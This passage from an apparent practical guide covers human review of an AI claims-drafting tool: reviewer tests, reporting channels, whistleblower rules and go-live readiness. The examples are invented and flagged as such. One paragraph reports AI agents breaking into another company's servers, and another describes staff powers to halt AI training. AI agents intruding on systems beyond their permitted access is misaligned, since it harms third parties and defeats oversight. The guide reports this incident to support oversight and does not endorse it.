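Reviewer B catches the most errors but is the worst at telling right drafts from wrong ones. In an ordinary week with 600 refusals, B's rates suggest that B would catch 22 wrong ones and overturn 288 correct ones. Reviewer C needs practice in finding errors, while B needs to learn what counts as a good reason to object. The scores are rough because they come from so few drafts, so the office should use them to choose coaching, not to rank people.

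How strong a reason should be depends on how rare errors are. Peh and colleagues give a standard formula, which for the claims office becomes:

required strength of evidence = (share of drafts that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (*K* ÷ *L*)

As in the review rule, *K* is the cost of overturning a correct draft and *L* is the loss from missing a wrong one. If both are £1,000, the threshold for refusals is 0.96 ÷ 0.04 = 24. A reviewer should object only to something at least 24 times as likely to turn up in a wrong refusal as in a correct one. Finding a receipt that is listed as missing in the draft easily meets this threshold, but a feeling that the letter reads oddly does not.

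In the test, where half the drafts are wrong, the required strength is only 1. Reviewers who adjust to that will object too readily when they return to the real queue, so the instructions should tell them to apply their everyday standard. The test shows whether reviewers can find errors, but the high share of errors also keeps them alert. Seeding errors in the live queue shows whether they still find them when the work is monotonous.

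### Pass mark, retest and refresher

The office could set the pass mark with the Angoff method, which is common in professional examinations and, unlike a fixed mark such as 80%, accounts for how hard the drafts are. Experienced judges estimate the chance that a barely competent person would get each question right, and the sum of their average estimates becomes the mark. If three senior assessors gave the 12 wrong drafts an average of 0.66, the mark would be 7.9, or 8 in practice. The office could also require reviewers to leave at least 11 of the 12 right drafts alone. Reviewers must meet both conditions, so that a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on the other.

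Reviewers should fail the test if they make certain mistakes, whatever their score. Peh and colleagues reserve automatic failure for errors that would mislead or harm someone and that a competent person working without AI would practically never make. Pasting a claimant's details into a public chatbot is such an error, but missing one blurred receipt is not, because careful people miss those too.

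Speed should not count towards the result. Someone who approves every draft unread will always finish first.

Even a sensible mark will sort some people wrongly:

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Chance of catching at least 8 of 12 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 93% |
| 65% | 58% |
| 45% | 11% |

If every handler had a true catch rate of exactly 65%, about 17 of the 40 would score below the pass mark at the first sitting by chance. The office could still launch, because the other 23 could cover the 100 hours of refusal reviews at less than five hours a week each. But it should treat a score of 6 or 7 out of 12 as a reason for another sitting rather than as proof that someone cannot do the job.

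Before a retest, the trainer goes through the missed drafts with the reviewer, and the retest uses new drafts. The number of attempts needs a limit, because a reviewer with a true catch rate of 45% has an 11% chance of reaching 8 at one sitting but a 30% chance of doing so at least once in three. After two failures, the reviewer could either decide claims by hand or review drafts with a colleague who checks every decision, then retake the test the following quarter.

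Each pass should expire after a set period. A year is reasonable, though no study establishes it. The office would notice earlier problems through its monthly seeded errors and quarterly sessions without the tool. It can also end a pass early when an update makes earlier training misleading, a criterion included in OMB's definition of a "significant modification". For example, if version 3.3 reads handwriting well but misquotes policy clauses, a reviewer trained on version 3.2 will be checking for the wrong errors.

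The test drafts need replacing at the same time, because small changes can alter a model's errors. On one of Peh and colleagues' tasks, adding six facts to the materials reduced one fault from nine runs in ten to four in ten. Before releasing an update, the office should therefore collect errors from the new version, show them to reviewers in a short session, and give each reviewer half a dozen new drafts to judge.

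The office will not know at first whether passing the test predicts good work. Peh and colleagues have not yet compared their results with supervisors' judgements of real work. After six months of seeded errors, the office could compare the share caught by people who passed comfortably with the share caught by those who only just passed. If the shares are about the same, the test isn't measuring the skill the office needs.

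## Setting up channels for concerns and acting on them

A reviewer who corrects a wrong draft helps one claimant. Others may have the same problem, and the reviewer can help them only by telling someone who can search for their claims, press the provider for a fix or pause the tool. On the day the chief constable of West Midlands Police told MPs that the force did not use AI, others in the force already knew about the Copilot search.

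### One report from start to finish

Suppose a claimant calls about a refusal letter. The letter says there was no receipt for a stolen bicycle, but the claimant remembers sending a photograph of the receipt. The handler who takes the call finds the photograph in the file. Both the tool and the reviewer who approved the refusal had missed it.

The handler should report this even though the office can pay the claim within the hour. Staff can raise a concern without proof and even if no harm has been done. They will need examples of what to report, because many people would report a crash but not a badly reasoned letter. Qualifyze, which audits suppliers to the drug industry, has a channel for AI concerns and lists what belongs there, including misleading outputs, unfair outcomes, unauthorised use and lack of human oversight. In the claims office, lack of oversight would include a team leader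 telling reviewers to approve the afternoon's queue unread.

The handler presses a button on the claim screen, which sends the report to the claims quality manager. The form asks what looks wrong and whether it could still be happening. The software adds the rest:

- the documents the tool had when it wrote the draft;
- the draft and the letter that went out;
- the tool's version and settings;
- the reviewer's name and the time of approval.

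The office has to keep the original draft because the tool may write a different one if somebody runs the claim again. It needs the list of documents because the photograph may have arrived two days after the draft. In that case the problem is how the office handles late documents, not the tool.

The quality manager, or the team leader on shift, sorts each report:

| Kind of report | Example | A person answers within | Next step |
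|---|---|---|---|
| Grave | The tool pays the wrong person, or a letter reveals another claimant's details | 15 minutes | Decide at once whether to pause the tool |
| Wrong decision already sent | Refusal of a valid claim | The same working day | Put it right and search for similar claims |
| Error caught in time | A reviewer corrects a draft | No personal answer, only an automatic receipt | Count by type every week |
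| Misuse of the tool | Reviewers approve drafts unread | The next working day | Internal audit investigates |

Reports of misuse go straight to internal audit because they may be about the quality manager.

The bicycle claim was wrongly refused, and the letter has already gone out. The quality manager arranges payment and then looks for other refusals that rest on photographed or handwritten documents. About 60 drafts a week rest on such documents, and 12 of them are wrong. Reviewers caught 85% of such errors in the seeded test. At that rate they stop about 10 of the 12, so about 50 of these refusals go out each week and 2 of them are wrong. Over four weeks, that is about 200 letters with 7 errors. Having a second reader check them would take 33 hours and cost £1,200. Even if that reader found only half of the errors, claimants who had never complained would receive about £3,600.

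The handler hears the same day that the claimant will get the money. Within two weeks, the handler also hears what the search found and what the office has changed, or why it has changed nothing. In a survey of 773 doctors and nurses in South Australia, published by Sue Evans and colleagues in 2006, lack of feedback was the most commonly named barrier to reporting (58% of doctors and 62% of nurses).

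Finally, the quality manager tells the provider about the fault, because other customers may have it too. Providers should in turn tell the people who monitor a tool about model changes, as the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend, because an update may call for an unplanned check.

### Why a quiet channel proves little

About 22 wrong decisions a week reach claimants. Roughly 8 are wrong refusals that reviewers missed, and the rest are nearly all of the 14 wrong payouts, most of which nobody checks. If staff report 2 of the 22, the office learns of only one error in eleven, so managers can't treat the number of reports as a count of errors.

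Reviewers also report the errors they catch, about 16 a week if they follow the procedure. That number does not directly measure the errors they miss.

The one-in-eleven figure is invented, but real channels also miss a great deal. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared hospitals' incident reports with harm that physicians had found in Medicare patients' records. Staff had reported 14% of the events, or one in seven. They had not thought of another 61% as reportable, and the remaining 25% were events of a kind they usually reported but had not reported this time. A second study by the inspector general, published in 2025, found that hospitals had failed to capture half of the harm. Reporting may have improved, or the two studies may have counted differently.

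Staff did not recognise most of the unreported events (61%) as reportable, which suggests that fear is not the main obstacle. Protection from retaliation would not help staff recognise these events. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research and quality, advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI-related safety event, add AI categories to their incident reports, set up clear routes for reporting and investigating events, and give frontline staff a way to flag worrying outputs. It also advises that risk managers learn how AI can contribute to harm or hide its source.

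It can be hard to tell whether AI contributed to a safety problem. In 2024 Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 safety reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had received about medical devices containing AI. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them (25%), while another 148 (34%) held too little information to tell. These devices were already known to contain AI, so the share of unclear reports is probably higher where staff do not know that a program uses it. A form that records the tool and its version automatically avoids part of this problem, but staff still need to know that the tool exists to report a concern about it.

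### How many reports should prompt an investigation

Two reports a week is an average, and some weeks will bring more by chance. If reports arrive independently at an average rate of *λ* a week, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* reports:

P(*k*) = *λ*ᵏ × e^(−*λ*) ÷ *k*!

If reports average two a week (*λ* = 2), six or more will occur by chance in 1.7% of weeks, or about one week in 60, so six is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. A trigger of five would produce a false alarm about every 19 weeks.

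The trigger works well for large changes but badly for small ones. If the number of wrong decisions tripled and staff kept reporting one in eleven, the office would have a 55% chance of reaching six reports in the first week. If the number only doubled, the chance would be 21%. Reports of errors caught in time give an earlier warning because there are more of them. With an average of 16 a week, there would be 26 or more in only 1.3% of weeks. If the error rate for refusals doubled, the office would have about an 85% chance of reaching 26 in the first week, provided reviewers kept catching and reporting the same share.

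Three weeks in a row without any reports of wrong decisions should also prompt the quality manager to check that the button works and ask the handlers whether anyone has discouraged them from using it. One week without reports is common (14%), but three in a row would happen by chance only once in about 400 three-week periods.

These calculations assume that reports are independent, which they often aren't. Six people may report the same claim, or the quality manager may have reminded everyone about the button on Monday. Six reports alone therefore justify reading the claims behind them, but not pausing the tool.

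One serious report is enough to act on. If a handler reports that the tool has sent a payment to a stranger, the quality manager or team leader should be able to pause the tool without waiting for a second case.

Some industries let anyone stop the work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to halt the line, and the stop-work programmes common in construction. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar power for a hypothetical US government project to build AI as capable as people. Any member of the technical staff could immediately halt the training of a model, but keeping it halted would require increasingly senior approval. Because someone might abuse that power, Hastings-Woodhouse also considers an alternative in which staff request a pause and a separate team must review the request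 quickly.

The claims office has in effect chosen the alternative, since a reviewer has to ask the quality manager or team leader. This works only if one of them answers within the 15 minutes. If they are too slow, the office could let any reviewer hold all unsent refusals for one hour, which would delay about 15 letters.

### Channels that inform and channels that decide

Finding a photograph in the file settles whether the bicycle refusal was wrong, but some concerns are disagreements that checking a file can't resolve. For example, a reviewer might argue that the tool should stop drafting refusals from photographed documents because 20% were wrong in the test. The quality manager might reply that reviewers catch most of those errors and only about two a week reach claimants. Both are right about the numbers, so someone has to decide how many wrong refusals are too many.

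Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes *reporting* mechanisms, which make leaders aware of dissent but hardly oblige them to respond, from *resolution* mechanisms, which are meant to settle the dispute. US agencies tend to use resolution mechanisms for technical disagreements. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who thinks a safety decision is wrong can submit a "differing professional opinion". A panel of three reviews it, and ideally its members have the right expertise and come from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can remain anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and can appeal the outcome. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the surrogate useful because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using dissent channels, and agencies have occasionally retaliated despite rules against it.

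The claims office could set up a smaller version. An internal auditor, a senior assessor and someone from another department would hear both sides and give a written decision within ten working days. The head of claims would have to carry out the decision or explain to the board why not, and the reviewer could appeal to the board's audit committee. Few reports would need this, but if the office has only a reporting mechanism, the head of claims can acknowledge the reviewer's objection without acting on it.

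A policy's wording usually shows whether anyone has to act on a concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal audit. The scores measure only what the companies wrote down, so actual practice may be better or worse, and a developer's policy on catastrophic risk covers much more than staff concerns. But a deployer can check its own policy for the same vague wording, since a policy that says managers "may consider" a concern does not require them to do so.

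### Named, confidential or anonymous

Colleagues may learn who made a named report. The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it but does not tell others. An anonymous report protects the reporter best because nobody knows who made it, but that also makes it difficult to ask the reporter what they saw.

Aviation adopted confidential reporting after a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction for the approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 the reports have gone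 instead to the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System now gets roughly 100,000 reports a year. People give their names when they report so that NASA's analysts can call with questions, and the analysts then remove anything that identifies the person. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA warns that the reports cannot show how often anything happens, because reporting is voluntary.

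The claims office could copy both parts of this bargain. It could promise not to discipline anyone, including the reviewer who missed the receipt, for an honest mistake revealed by a prompt report. Without this promise, handlers would be reluctant to report errors that a colleague had approved. The promise would not cover deliberate misuse. Reports about managers should go to somebody with no say over pay or promotion, which is another reason to send them to internal audit.

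An anonymous report that includes a claim number would almost identify its author, because only 40 people handle claims and the system log shows who opened each file. Anonymous reports make more sense for concerns about how people use the tool, which don't need a claim number. If the software gave reporters a code for reading replies, internal audit could ask them questions without learning their names.

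### The existing system or a new one

A separate channel for AI concerns is more visible, and its staff will understand the tool. But people have to know that AI caused a problem to choose that channel, and Handley and colleagues' reviewers often could not tell whether it had, even when reading the report. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to use existing safety systems where possible. Their examples of AI events include unsafe recommendations, a major loss of performance after an update and biased outputs, and they want hospitals to record near misses as well as harm.

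The claims office should therefore add the question "Was an AI tool involved?" to the form it already uses for mistakes and complaints. The answers should include "don't know", and the quality manager should look into reports with that answer too.

### Inside the organisation or outside it

The same guidance calls for "voluntary, blinded reporting" to an independent organisation. Hospitals would send details of AI-related events without naming themselves or their patients, and that organisation would look for patterns and warn others. The guidance suggests using the Patient Safety Organizations that the federal government already lists for confidential reporting, and mentions a registry that the Coalition planned to open.

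Pooling reports across hospitals can reveal rare mistakes that a single hospital could miss. Suppose a tool makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 uses, and each hospital uses it 500 times a month. One hospital would see the mistake about every 20 months and might put it down to bad luck. A hundred hospitals would together see about five a month. Even if staff reported only one in seven, whoever received the pooled reports would learn of eight or nine a year. Pooling matters most for small hospitals, which can do least on their own. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, note that nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and they doubt that every hospital should do all this work separately.

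Because the reports are blinded, a patient cannot find out from them which hospital had the problem. The guidance justifies voluntary reporting partly as a way to avoid regulation that might hold back innovation, which the Coalition's technology companies presumably also want to avoid. Voluntary reports will also be incomplete in the same way as internal ones. Hospitals may still feel some pressure to take part. Palmieri and colleagues expect the guidance to influence what courts regard as reasonable care, so a hospital without any reporting process might have to justify that in court.

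An insurer could ask the tool's provider to pool reports from all its customers. The provider knows the product best but has a commercial reason to play down its faults, so it might be better to send the reports to a trade association.

### Protection and outside routes

The voluntary standard ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on reporting concerns. According to *Reporting of concerns*, a page by the consultancy AvISO, the control requires an organisation to set up a process for reporting concerns about its "role with respect to an AI system throughout its life cycle". This covers the organisation's own conduct as well as software faults. The standard's guidance adds that the people who receive reports should have the power to investigate and resolve them, and that people who raise concerns should be protected from reprisals. An organisation seeking certification can leave out a control if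 it justifies the omission, so a customer should ask whether the organisation has included this one.

In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the text published by Osborne Clarke. National laws implementing the directive must require organisations with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers, contractors and former staff may also go directly to an authority. They are protected even if they are mistaken, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported.

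The protection covers only breaches of certain laws. A handler who reported that reviewers had 40 seconds per claim would probably not be reporting a breach of the AI Act, because the claims tool is not high-risk. The handler would have to rely on the office's own promise for protection.

Managers sometimes fear that protecting people who raise concerns will encourage malicious reports. Women in AI, a non-profit network, cites a 2026 study by Beri and Baker of 30 historical whistleblowing cases in 15 industries, in which at least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral reasons. This is only mildly reassuring, because historical cases are mostly ones where the whistleblower had a valid concern, so they cannot show how many ordinary complaints are spiteful.

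#### Serious incidents

Deployers of high-risk systems will have to report some events themselves. Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This duty starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. A serious incident is one in which a malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to:

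- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

If a life insurer's pricing tool unlawfully charged people more because of their ethnicity, the insurer would probably have to report this as a breach of fundamental rights, even though nobody had been hurt.

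The provider then has at most 15 days to report to the authorities, 10 if somebody has died, and 2 for serious disruption to critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the same rules apply to the deployer. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. When an organisation becomes aware is open to argument, so a cautious deployer would count from the day a member of staff reported the incident. If that report sat unread for two weeks, there would be almost no time left to meet the 15-day deadline.

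An incomplete first report is acceptable if a complete one follows. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation, and the deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months. A deployer should therefore save the evidence before anyone installs a fix.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even when an organisation permits staff to talk to outsiders, it and its staff can disagree about what the permission covered. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not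 give details.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. The three researchers wrote in a letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

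The public record does not show who is right. Under either account, people whose work included contact with an outside investigator lost their jobs in a dispute involving what they had shared. Before a deployer lets an outside auditor in, it should write down which documents staff may hand over, who clears the doubtful ones and how quickly. Someone outside the management line should also review any plan to dismiss a person who has recently raised a concern, because colleagues will draw conclusions from the dismissal whatever the real reason for it.

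### Routes for affected people

The claimant with the bicycle found an error that the tool and a reviewer had both missed, because the claimant knew about the photograph. AHRQ similarly recommends encouraging patients to speak up when a visit summary or treatment plan looks wrong, but notes that they often do not know AI was involved.

US and EU rules give affected people different routes:

| | Memorandum M-25-21 (US agencies, high-impact AI) | EU AI Act (listed high-risk uses) |
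|---|---|---|
| Notice | Not among the seven minimum practices | Deployers must tell people that they are subject to the system |
| Explanation | Not among the minimum practices | The role of the AI and the main elements of the decision |
| Human review | Timely review, when appropriate | No general right in the Act |
| Challenge | A chance to appeal against negative impacts, when appropriate | A complaint to the authorities about a breach of the Act |
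| Feedback | An option for users and the public, where appropriate | No general duty |

OMB lets agencies adapt an existing appeals process and tells them not to place unnecessary burdens on people. But its memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person could not sue an agency solely for ignoring it. The memorandum it replaced required agencies to notify people of adverse decisions in which AI played a part. Without that notice, a person can still appeal but may not know to ask whether the software misread a document.

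The EU's duty to give notice starts on 2 December 2027, but the right to complain has applied since 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation formally began on the same day, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the rules defining those systems apply. The GDPR can already entitle a person to have a human intervene in a fully automated decision and to contest the result.

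The claims office's refusal letters mention the tool and explain how to ask for a second review. The claimant should be able to ask by telephone, without a form. A different reviewer should then decide the claim without seeing the draft or the first reviewer's decision. In Britain, a claimant who is still unhappy can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free once the insurer has given its final answer, or after eight weeks.

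Most people will not appeal. In 2023, people with health plans from the US federal insurance marketplace appealed against fewer than 1% of refused claims, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Insurers changed their decision in 44% of those appeals. If the office's claimants appealed as rarely, the 8 wrong refusals a week would produce one appeal about every 12 weeks. They may well appeal more often, since many American refusals concern a bill that the hospital, not the patient, has to sort out. But the office cannot treat a small number of appeals as evidence that its refusals are right. Each successful appeal should go to the quality manager as a report of a wrong decision and lead to the same search for similar claims.

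## Taking the decision to go live

The claims office now has a limits statement, a table of decision rights, a ten-step procedure, trained reviewers and a button for reporting concerns. The head of claims has to decide whether these work well enough for the tool to go live, and sign to accept the remaining risk.

A list of finished documents is a poor basis for that signature. West Midlands Police had apparently written a policy on Copilot before the invented match got into its report. A tick beside "route for concerns in place" shows only that somebody designed a route, so the office should send a test concern to see whether anyone answers. It should ask for a demonstration of every other preparation too, and set each pass mark before it sees the result, because people who are keen to launch will otherwise tend to decide that whatever they measured was good enough.

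Some things can't be demonstrated until the tool is working on real claims, so how the office starts affects what it can know when it decides.

### Ways to start

| Way to start | What it reveals | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the tool drafts live claims but nobody sees the drafts | Error rates on current claims, missing data, breakdowns | Shows nothing about how people will use the drafts |
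| Small pilot: a few handlers use the tool for a fixed period | Skipped steps, confusing screens, time per review | Too few claims to show rare errors |
| Staged rollout: more handlers join after each successful check | Whether reviews and support keep up as numbers grow | Takes longer, with two ways of working side by side |
| Full launch: everyone starts on the same day | How the whole office copes | Any fault affects every claimant at once |

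Silent running is common in medicine. *STEP* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes the usual method. The hospital freezes the system so it cannot change during the test, runs it on live cases and hides its predictions from clinicians. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that began with a silent run and used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

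Silent running would give the claims office a more precise estimate of the tool's error rate for little extra work. Handlers already decide every claim by hand, so an assessor needs to read only the files where the handler and the hidden draft disagree. Over four weeks the tool would draft 2,400 refusals. If the assessor found that 96 of them were wrong, the rate would still be 4%, as in the local test, but the 95% interval would narrow to between 3.3% and 4.9%. The office could finally say that the tool probably meets a limit of 5%. This method misses any claim that the tool and the handler both got wrong, but the local test was less likely to miss such claims and also gave 4%.

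*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical accuracy, but relatively few discussed how people would work with the tool. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that silent trials also cannot show whether a tool saves time, because nobody is using it.

Measuring the catch rate requires reviewers and a live queue, so the office has to plant errors during a pilot. A very small pilot would be slow. Four handlers with a tenth of the claims would see 60 refusals a week, and planting more than about one error a week would make the queue noticeably worse than normal. At that rate, planting 40 errors would take 40 weeks. With half the handlers and half the claims, the office could plant five a week and finish in eight weeks.

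Starting with half the claims also saves most of the money. Deciding 2,000 claims by hand takes 1,000 hours a week, but the 40 handlers have only 600 hours for this work. Suppose agency staff cover the other 400 hours at £36 an hour, which costs £14,400 a week. In the half-size pilot, deciding 1,000 claims by hand and reviewing the tool's drafts for the rest would take about 560 hours a week, so the agency staff could leave on the first day.

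The National Audit Office, which examines public spending in the UK, warns of pilots "drifting into live use without proper controls" in its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026). It advises organisations to start with small, low-risk uses and to be clear about how they will decide whether to stop, expand or redesign. The claims office could set the software to stop drafting at the end of the eighth week unless the head of claims has signed.

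The Digital Medicine Society's (DiMe) *Deploy with confidence* advises against a full launch on one day unless the tool is simple to integrate and urgently needed, and the organisation is well prepared.

### What US agencies must do

US federal agencies can exempt a pilot from the seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. In memorandum M-25-21, OMB sets four conditions:

- the pilot is limited in scale and duration;
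- the agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification;
- people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice;
- the agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable.

OMB does not say how many people or weeks count as limited, and an agency might struggle to defend a pilot that covered half of all claims. The exemption also does not protect the people in the pilot, who can lose money or a benefit as they could after a full launch. The claims office should therefore test the pause and the route for concerns before the pilot as well as after it.

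Before full deployment, the agency must complete its impact assessment. Besides the independent review and signature, this covers:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process;
- the quality of the data and the capability of the model;
- the effects on privacy and civil rights;
- the schedule for reassessment;
- the costs and any savings.

The agency also has to consider the effects of *not* using AI. A form that listed only the tool's risks would make doing nothing look safe.

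The agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply with the minimum practices. It also needs a plan for stopping a tool that performs badly, and must stop using the tool if it cannot properly reduce the risk.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how agencies responded to the 3 April 2026 compliance deadline. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every non-compliant use. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. The duty to discontinue non-compliant uses evidently led some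 agencies to stop using tools, but the inventory entries are self-reported.

### The readiness table

The claims office fills in this table at the end of the pilot. The results are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Preparation | Demonstration | Threshold | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Wrong refusals in four weeks of silent running | Upper end of the interval at most 5% | 4.9% | Yes |
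| Knowledge of limits | Each handler explains, without notes, where the tool errs most and what to do about it | 36 of 40 | 37 | Yes |
| Right to pause | A team leader stops the tool while the quality manager is away | 15 minutes | 6 minutes, on the second attempt | Yes |
| Human judgement | Refusals sent during the pilot without a reviewer's decision | None | None of 2,400 | Yes |
| Errors caught | Reviewers correct seeded errors | 24 of 40 | 26 | Yes |
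| Correct drafts kept | Share of correct refusals that reviewers overturn | At most 2% | 1% | Yes |
| Procedure | Average time for the ten steps | 10 minutes | 9.6 minutes | Yes |
| Fallback | Average time to decide a claim by hand, from files and templates stored outside the tool | 30 minutes | 29 minutes | Yes |
| Training | Handlers who have passed the work-sample test | 20 | 23 | Yes |
| Grave concern | A person answers an unannounced test report | 15 minutes | 9 minutes | Yes |
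| Wrong decision already sent | A person answers an unannounced test report | Same working day | 9 days | **No** |

When the office first practised pausing the tool, the team leader had no password. The office should record this, because the drill was meant to find such problems.

Each row has to pass on its own. If an office combined the rows into one score, it would get 10 out of 11, or 91%, which looks excellent but doesn't show that a claimant's complaint could go unread for over a week.

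But requiring a pass on all 11 tests in the table could also hold back an office that is ready. Suppose a ready office has a 95% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all 11 is 0.95¹¹, or 57%. It would fail at least one test more than four times in ten, so it needs to decide in advance how it will treat a failure.

The thresholds also involve judgement. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 65% would fall short of 24 out of 40 about one time in five, and reviewers with a true rate of 50% would pass about one time in seven. Under the review rule alone, a much lower threshold would be enough, because reviewing refusals is worthwhile at any catch rate above 15%. The office asks for more because at 15% about 20 wrong refusals a week would reach claimants.

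### What to do about the failed item

The unanswered report was about a fictional claimant whose refusal letter did not take a receipt into account. It went to the quality manager's inbox while she or he was on leave, and the team leaders could not open it. The serious report got through because reports of that kind also ring the team leader's phone.

In an ordinary week the damage would be small, because staff report about two wrong decisions and those claimants would wait nine days for an answer. But suppose an update raised the error rate for refusals to 20% during the manager's leave. If reviewers caught 65% of the errors, about eight wrong refusals would reach claimants each working day, or nearly 60 before anyone read the first report. Reviewers' reports of errors caught in time would normally give an earlier warning, but the quality manager also counts those, so they would go uncounted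 during the leave.

The repair is easy. The systems manager can send reports to a shared queue in a day, but the office needs about a week to test it properly. The head of claims has three options for that week:

| Choice | Staff hours for the week | Agency cost | Wrong refusals by the tool that reach claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay: stop the pilot and decide everything by hand | 1,000 | £14,400 | None |
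| Narrower launch: use the tool's payouts, decide its refusals by hand | 308 | None | None |
| Accept the risk: launch in full | 108 | None | About 8 |

The narrower launch is the best choice. Handlers would decide 600 refusals by hand without seeing the drafts, including the refusals that the pilot group had been reviewing, and this fits easily within their 600 hours. The other two options are hard to justify. Delay costs £14,400, mostly to protect two people from a late answer, and accepting the risk would leave claimants to bear something the office could remove within days. Under the narrower launch, some claimants would still receive wrong refusals, because handlers make mistakes too. Someone with a wrong payout might also wait for an answer, but the loss would usually be about £50.

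The head of claims should write down what failed, who will fix it and by when. During the week, internal audit sends five more test reports at different hours, with the quality manager's account set to "away". If any report is still unanswered at the end of the working day, refusals stay manual. The office should also check every other task that depends on one person's inbox.

The office could reasonably accept a smaller failure. If handlers had taken 31 minutes per claim by hand instead of 30, for example, it could launch and correct its estimate of the backlog.

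### A British checklist and an American certificate

The AI Readiness Project, commissioned by NHS England and the Health Foundation, separates two questions that the claims office's table combines. *Shaping Safer AI Adoption* (Webb, 2026) describes *decision-making readiness* as the ability to make an informed choice about whether to adopt a particular technology, and *implementation readiness* as the ability to put it into practice safely. An organisation with strong implementation readiness could still buy a tool it has no use for.

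The project has produced a document for each. The Assurance Framework supports the choice and lists five categories of harm (external, financial, operational, service outcomes and workforce) and five kinds of control (organisational structure, human capital, problem formulation, adoption integration, and evaluation and monitoring). With the Checklist, users identify the harm one specific tool could do, record the controls they already have, and get advice on filling the gaps. For the claims tool, an overlooked receipt would be a harm to service outcomes, and a trained reviewer would be a human capital control.

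Both documents are initial versions. The team was still testing them through a national survey and interviews when Webb described them in May 2026, and the University of Birmingham's *AI Readiness Checklist project* is due to run until 31 December. The framework is good for spotting harms that an office might forget, but the published description gives no pass marks, so a user would still have to decide what counts as adequate control.

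The Joint Commission's certification in the responsible use of AI assesses the whole organisation, not individual tools, so a certified hospital could still install a bad tool. The certification is voluntary and also open to healthcare organisations that the Joint Commission does not accredit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. It covers governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training.

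Executives of the Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that applicants for certification should keep a register of their AI products, track changes to them and train staff for specific roles and uses. They considered prescribing who should sit on the governing body but decided against it, because in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also do the maintenance. This makes the certificate attainable for a rural clinic, but it also means that two certified organisations may have done quite different things to earn it.

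Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to be certified. Its announcement lists the areas the Joint Commission assessed but gives no error rates, catch rates or results for patients, so a buyer or patient can't tell from it whether the network's staff notice wrong outputs.

### Whether checklists improve outcomes

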